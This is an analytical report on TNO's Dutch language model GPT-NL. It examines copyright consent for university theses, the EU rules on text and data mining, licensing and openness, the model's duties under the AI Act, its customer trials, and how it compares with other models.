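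| Dissertations | The PhD candidate or a publisher | Only with the owner's permission | After new doctoral regulations, a new licence and a working opt-out |
| Articles shared under the "Taverne" rule | The publisher | No | No |

The Taverne rule is a provision of Dutch copyright law under which universities put articles online six months after publication. Readers have access to them, but the publisher keeps the other rights. The group also considered whether universities held database rights in their repositories. It was unsure, and thought that such rights would not in any case let universities license texts that belong to others. At most, universities might be able to offer catalogue data, such as titles and years of publication.

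### Does GPT-NL need permission at all?

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner opts out. Article 3 separately allows it for scientific research by research organisations, and owners cannot opt out of that exception. The working group places GPT-NL under Article 4 because TNO will offer the model to companies as well as researchers.

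In May the group accepted that training a language model is a form of text and data mining. On that reading, TNO could lawfully train on any thesis freely available online without permission, as long as the student had not opted out. As far as the group knew, no student had. But no university had told its students that they could opt out, or set up a way to do it. In December the group therefore argued that universities would breach their duty of care if they gave permission retroactively.

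This is a good reason for universities not to endorse the use of old theses, but it doesn't show that the use would be illegal. Article 4 requires developers to respect opt-outs, but doesn't require anyone to have offered one. The group writes that existing theses "may not" be used, and that it would conclude this even without GPT-NL's own principles. The group is right about what universities can consent to, but whether TNO needs consent depends on how courts interpret Article 4.

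The group's main evidence that courts may interpret the text and data mining exception narrowly is a Munich court's ruling in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, which represents music rights holders. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that its chatbot reproduced them. It held that both the memorisation and the reproduction infringed copyright, and that the exception covered neither. The group inferred that developers must ask for permission in advance. It warned that if other courts agreed, students and publishers could claim damages from universities that had wrongly given permission, and could ask a judge to take GPT-NL off the market.

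The inference goes further than the ruling, which dealt with lyrics that the models had memorised. A thesis that a model sees a few times may leave nothing anyone could recover. EU legislation also counts against the inference. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training. The European Commission calls the exception "relevant" to training in a consultation to which Open Future (2026) responded. It is also seeking agreement on which machine-readable opt-outs developers must recognise, according to Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode*. A settled list would make it easier to use web pages lawfully than it was when the GPT-NL team chose its strict licence filter.

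When the working group wrote its advice, the Munich ruling could still be appealed. Lower courts in Europe had reached different results, and neither the Dutch Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice had decided whether training counts as text and data mining.

The Munich court treated memorised text inside a model as an infringement in its own right. If that approach prevails and a publisher leaves GPT-NL, keeping its articles out of the model's answers would not be enough to avoid infringement, unless the contract still allowed TNO to keep the memorised copy.

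### The credit that CC BY requires

The working group had no problem with CC0 articles, but it urged the directors to withdraw their "no objection" to CC BY. This licence requires users to credit the author and note any changes. A language model usually draws on many texts at once, so nobody can tell which authors to credit for a given answer, let alone what the model changed.

In May the group had been more optimistic. It suggested that GPT-NL could list its training texts on a website, and noted that a Dutch legal AI tool already gives sources with its answers. It had also found a statement by Creative Commons that its licences don't restrict uses allowed by a copyright exception. The duty to give credit therefore arises only if Article 4 doesn't cover training. In that case it would matter well beyond university articles, because GPT-NL accepts CC BY material throughout its public corpus.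 The team publishes descriptions of whole collections but doesn't name each author.

### Holding GPT-NL to its own rule

On its website, GPT-NL promised to use data only if the provider owns the rights or has a valid licence from the owner. The working group took this literally. One member asked whether the debate was outdated, since large companies had scraped the internet long ago. The group answered that other people's conduct was no excuse. Members also discussed whether GPT-NL should weaken or delete its promise and scrape the repositories like everyone else. The group concluded that this would be unethical and "downright hypocritical".

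GPT-NL knew it would lose good training text. In May it had described the university repositories as especially valuable for training and far better written than the social media posts that Meta planned to use. Keller would count this as another case of GPT-NL giving up text that the law probably allows it to use. But GPT-NL asks customers to choose it for its lawful data, so it can hardly make an exception for the universities, particularly when one of its partners, SURF, belongs to them.

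The group asked the directors to have their universities' legal departments assess the risk. Its advice came on 16 December 2025, too late to affect the first version of GPT-NL. The training chart in the March 2026 slides ends the day before. The advice could still affect version 2.0, for which TNO plans to collect more data.

The group outlined several arrangements for future theses. A university could keep theses off the public internet, publish them with a ban on AI training, or let each student decide. It could also publish only the theses of students who consent to AI training, and hide the rest from the public. This last option would be the easiest way to get GPT-NL many signatures, but it would give students less freedom than the newspapers had, since they could have refused TNO and kept publishing.

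## Who may use the model, and on what terms

Anyone can download GPT-NL's public corpus, but not the model itself. TNO publishes the code as open source and supplies the weights on request, under what it calls a controlled licence. TNO explains on its project page that it wants to know who uses GPT-NL and to tell those users about changes, for example after a data provider opts out.

This reason is sensible, because a provider's departure achieves little if customers keep running the old version, and TNO could not warn people who had downloaded it anonymously. But it justifies registration, not a fee. Meta asks people who download its Llama models to leave their contact details and accept its terms, but doesn't charge them. There are other reasons for a fee. The subsidy conditions require TNO to recover its running costs, and TNO has promised data owners half of the net licence revenue, which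 would be small if the weights were free.

The licence text doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether customers must install updates or whether they may pass on versions they have adapted.

### Fees and hosting

In 2024, Barbereau and Dom promised access for everyone at a non-profit fee. According to the university libraries (UKB), however, the project's assignment was to offer the model to companies and make it free for non-commercial parties, such as university researchers. Both accounts could be right if companies pay enough to cover the researchers' share, but TNO has not confirmed that research access will be free. Its February 2026 progress report mentions a "professional licence" and, separately, use for research, but gives no price for either.

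What public bodies will pay is even less clear. By UKB's description, a municipality would pay nothing because it is a non-commercial party. In the current trials, however, customers pay for staff hours, the licence and an optional "community fee", according to Computer Weekly, and the Interior Ministry finances three of the trials. Digital Government reported in April that the ministry's side expects GPT-NL to serve public services first and commercial users later, but TNO's customer page already addresses businesses. The order matters to the publishers because the licence income they hope to share is most likely to come from companies.

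The licence fee is only part of the cost. Customers can run GPT-NL on their own servers or in a private cloud, which suits confidential work but requires expensive hardware. The model's 26 billion parameters alone fill 52 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. In *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid*, a report for the Interior Ministry, van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues (2026) class models of this size among those that need a server with specialised chips. Officials at the workshops they held in March 2026 pointed out that not every public body has such equipment or the staff to maintain it.

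A hosted version would help smaller organisations. TNO is working on one, possibly with outside hosting providers, but has not announced a date or price.

### The wider release

The wider release does not appear to have happened by early December 2026. In February, R&D manager Frank Brinkkemper expected it in the autumn. In June, the national library, KB, expected a public version "at the end of the year". In late November, TNO's project page still had not announced a release.

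Recruitment for the trials has also gone more slowly than planned. The team wanted ten launching customers by spring, such as ministries, large financial institutions and other companies. In June the KB counted four, including itself. So for now the model is available to a small group of organisations that TNO has agreed to work with.

### How open is GPT-NL?

Van der Weide and colleagues offer a five-level scale of openness that can be used to check the label "open" from the 2023 announcement. They work at TNO and are assessing their employer's product for a ministry that is also paying to test it.

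| Level | What is available | Examples in the report for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Closed source | Access through the provider's service only | GPT-5, Claude Opus |
| Open code | Training code; weights under conditions | Phi-4 |
| Open weights | Weights, but no training data or code | Llama 4, Mistral 7B |
| Open research | Weights and code, but not all the data | DeepSeek R1, EuroLLM |
| Fully open source | Everything, including all training data | OLMo, Apertus |

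The scale doesn't include GPT-NL, but its description of "open code" fits the model almost exactly. That puts GPT-NL one step above ChatGPT's models and below Llama. In their discussion, van der Weide and colleagues call GPT-NL "niet-open" (not open), which is more candid than the heading "Open and transparent" on TNO's project page.

A single scale understates how open GPT-NL is about its training data, though. The public corpus contains about 95% of its training tokens, counting each text once, and about 59% of the Dutch ones. Llama and Mistral rank higher on the scale without publishing their training data. Researchers can therefore find out far more about where GPT-NL learned something than they can for either of those models, although Llama and Mistral are better for developers who want to start building immediately.

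GPT-NL does not meet the stricter standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software. As van der Weide and colleagues summarise the Initiative's definition for AI, anyone must be free to use, study, change and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. GPT-NL users must ask for permission. It is therefore fair to call the project transparent, but calling it open requires an explanation.

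Van der Weide and colleagues defend the restrictions by citing the business model, which compensates data owners and so prevents TNO from giving the training data away. This explains why the newspaper archives stay private, but not why the weights do, since a developer can publish weights without the training data.

In December 2025 the Norwegian government reached an agreement with the press, through the National Library of Norway, that allows Norwegian language models to be trained on newspapers and released publicly. The library added restrictions to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users may not deliberately recreate training material, and may not offer a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the rights holders. Commercial use is otherwise allowed. The library acknowledges that the licence is not open source because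 of these restrictions.

The Norwegian licence shows that publishers can accept public weights. It also gives them less control, since they have to find and pursue anyone who breaks the rules, and nobody can tell every user to switch to a new version. Dutch publishers would have a further objection, because their payment depends on customers buying licences.

Apertus, the Swiss model, goes further. Its developers released everything under Apache 2.0, which they could do because they relied on opt-outs instead of seeking permission. European developers who want both openness and strict consent would have to find enough good text that is already free to share, and there isn't much in Dutch.

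The label could affect who buys GPT-NL. One policy line from the ministry's workshops, "open or European, unless...", would require officials to justify choosing anything else. GPT-NL would qualify as European. If the government changed "or" to "and", GPT-NL would no longer qualify, but EuroLLM could. Van der Weide and colleagues recommend that the government settle its definitions. It would be better if someone other than TNO drafted them.

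### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models almost certainly apply to GPT-NL. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations during training for models that generate text. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter per token, which for GPT-NL gives 6 × 26 billion × 1.6 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³. This is above the threshold, but about one-fortieth of the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties.

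Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to:

- keep technical documentation on its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template.

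Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the provider also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. Van der Weide and colleagues describe the exemption too broadly when they write that non-commercial open-source models fall outside the Act, with exceptions for high-risk uses and some systems that deal directly with people. They are right that a provider can lose the exemption by charging money. GPT-NL does not qualify, both because its weights are not public and because TNO plans to charge for them, so TNO has all four duties.

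This should not take much work, because the project's technical documents and its paper on the public corpus already contain much of the required information. Its descriptions of individual collections on Hugging Face could supply most of the public summary, but the template requires a single overview of the whole training set, and GPT-NL does not appear to have published one. TNO should have it ready by the time it puts the model on the market.

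Explicit consent makes the copyright duty in Article 53(1)(c) much easier to meet, because a developer who has a publisher's permission doesn't need to search for that publisher's opt-out. Van Oort and colleagues go further and claim that consent immediately satisfies the duty. But the article requires a policy, which is a procedure covering all the training data, and partners licensed only about 5% of GPT-NL's tokens to the project. Most of the rest was in the public domain or under a general licence whose author may never have thought about AI. Consent also has to come from the rights holder, and the university libraries' "no objection" did not come from one.

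In its March 2026 slides, TNO claimed that GPT-NL met *all* requirements of the AI Act, privacy law and copyright law. On its customer page, TNO more cautiously promises to follow the "principles" of the AI Act. The cautious version is easier to defend because, as Van der Weide and colleagues note, Europe has no technical standards for language models yet, and no independent method for assessing them.

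### The trials

In each of the first trials, a TNO team installs GPT-NL on the customer's own systems, tests it for three to six months and then adapts it to particular tasks. The KB and the newspaper publisher DPG Media joined later.

| Trial | Task for GPT-NL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, a chatbot for municipalities | Answer residents' questions | The models Gem uses now |
| HIP, a writing aid for officials | Draft letters and check that they are easy to understand | The best model HIP uses now |
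| Assistant for Overheid.nl, the government's website | Answer questions about public services | The current commercial model |
| NFI | Sort forensic evidence, after fine-tuning | The NFI's current models |
| TNO | Work with confidential documents; exact task undecided at the start | Not announced |
| KB | Help users search old newspapers, books and magazines | Not announced |
| DPG Media | Support journalists in the newsroom | Not announced |

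The first three tasks could help the public. Gem held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024, and HIP deals with letters about matters such as debts and benefits, where a misunderstanding can cost the recipient money. The trials also rightly compare GPT-NL with the models that officials already have.

No results from the seven appear to be public. The first five began in February, so their initial tests should have finished by the end of August, and the KB planned to finish in mid-November. When TNO introduced the DPG Media test on 10 November, it asked whether a Dutch model can support journalists without compromising their tone of voice, standards and editorial autonomy. It is too early to expect an answer.

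All the known testers have a connection to the project, as a developer, a data supplier or, in the Interior Ministry's case, the body leading its current phase. Their findings still have value, and knowing the project may help them spot its faults sooner. But none of them is an ordinary customer who could choose any model and has nothing to gain from GPT-NL's success. A bank's decision to pay for the model after testing it would be stronger evidence.

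GPT-NL might struggle with long texts. According to the March 2026 slides, it can process 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words, while many current models can handle more than 100,000 tokens. The Overheid.nl assistant and the KB's search tool look up relevant passages and pass them to the model with the question. GPT-NL has to fit its instructions, the passages, the question and its answer into those 3,000 words, which is enough for a few web pages but not for a long policy document.

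A letter fits easily, so HIP looks like a better match. The weakness here is the fine-tuning. The team asked people to write example instructions and answers, and had about 10,000, which it called "quite small". The examples of simplified text were poor, although simplification is one of the three main functions TNO advertises, along with summarising and answering questions from documents.

The team described three stages of fine-tuning and had focused only on the first, which teaches a model to follow instructions. The second stage, which adjusts safety and tone to people's preferences, matters for a chatbot that talks to residents, who may be angry or in trouble. Founder Selmar Smit told IO+ in July 2025 that extensive tests for inappropriate and dangerous answers would come before the first outside trials. The results of those tests don't appear to be public.

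The NFI's trial may be the most promising. Sorting evidence into categories requires less general knowledge than answering residents' questions, and the institute can fine-tune the model on its own data. The institute also has existing models to compare it with and experts who can check its answers.

### Performance against current alternatives

The team says GPT-NL beats "ChatGPT-3" and OLMo2 at summarising, but a ministry would be unlikely to choose either of those models today. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) warns that developers often pick their own benchmarks and use the results as marketing, and the warning applies to these comparisons.

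The same article makes a fair point in GPT-NL's defence, that a model with a low score on one benchmark may still suit a particular task. GPT-NL's poor results on the four Dutch tests that Keller cites therefore do not prove that it will fail at writing letters. They do put the burden of proof on TNO, which could meet it by publishing the trial results. For HIP, residents could read pairs of letters, one from each model, without knowing which model wrote which, and answer questions about what they had to do next. A few hundred pairs would show any large difference.

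The project has lowered its ambitions. In July 2025 Smit believed its approach would ultimately lead to "the same level of performance". By September 2026 the team was telling Privacy First that GPT-NL was not meant to compete with the largest international models, and that its strength lay in specialised uses for organisations that want control over their data.

This is a more realistic goal, but it gives GPT-NL different competitors. An organisation that wants to keep its data in-house cannot run ChatGPT on its own servers, but it can run Mistral Small 3.2, one of the models in Keller's comparison. That model is made by a French company, has about as many parameters as GPT-NL and is free under Apache 2.0. Van der Weide and colleagues rightly point out that foreign investors could take over Mistral, though customers would keep the weights they had already downloaded. Either model would let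 customers keep confidential documents in-house. GPT-NL adds Dutch public ownership and much better knowledge of the training data, and customers will have to decide whether these are worth a fee and possibly weaker answers.

*Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) describes Vlam, a chat tool for civil servants that is meant to become the central government's sovereign alternative to commercial AI services. A broad rollout is expected in the second half of 2026. Vlam is a platform, so it could in principle offer GPT-NL alongside other models. Civil servants could then try the models on the same work, and the government could publish which ones they kept using.
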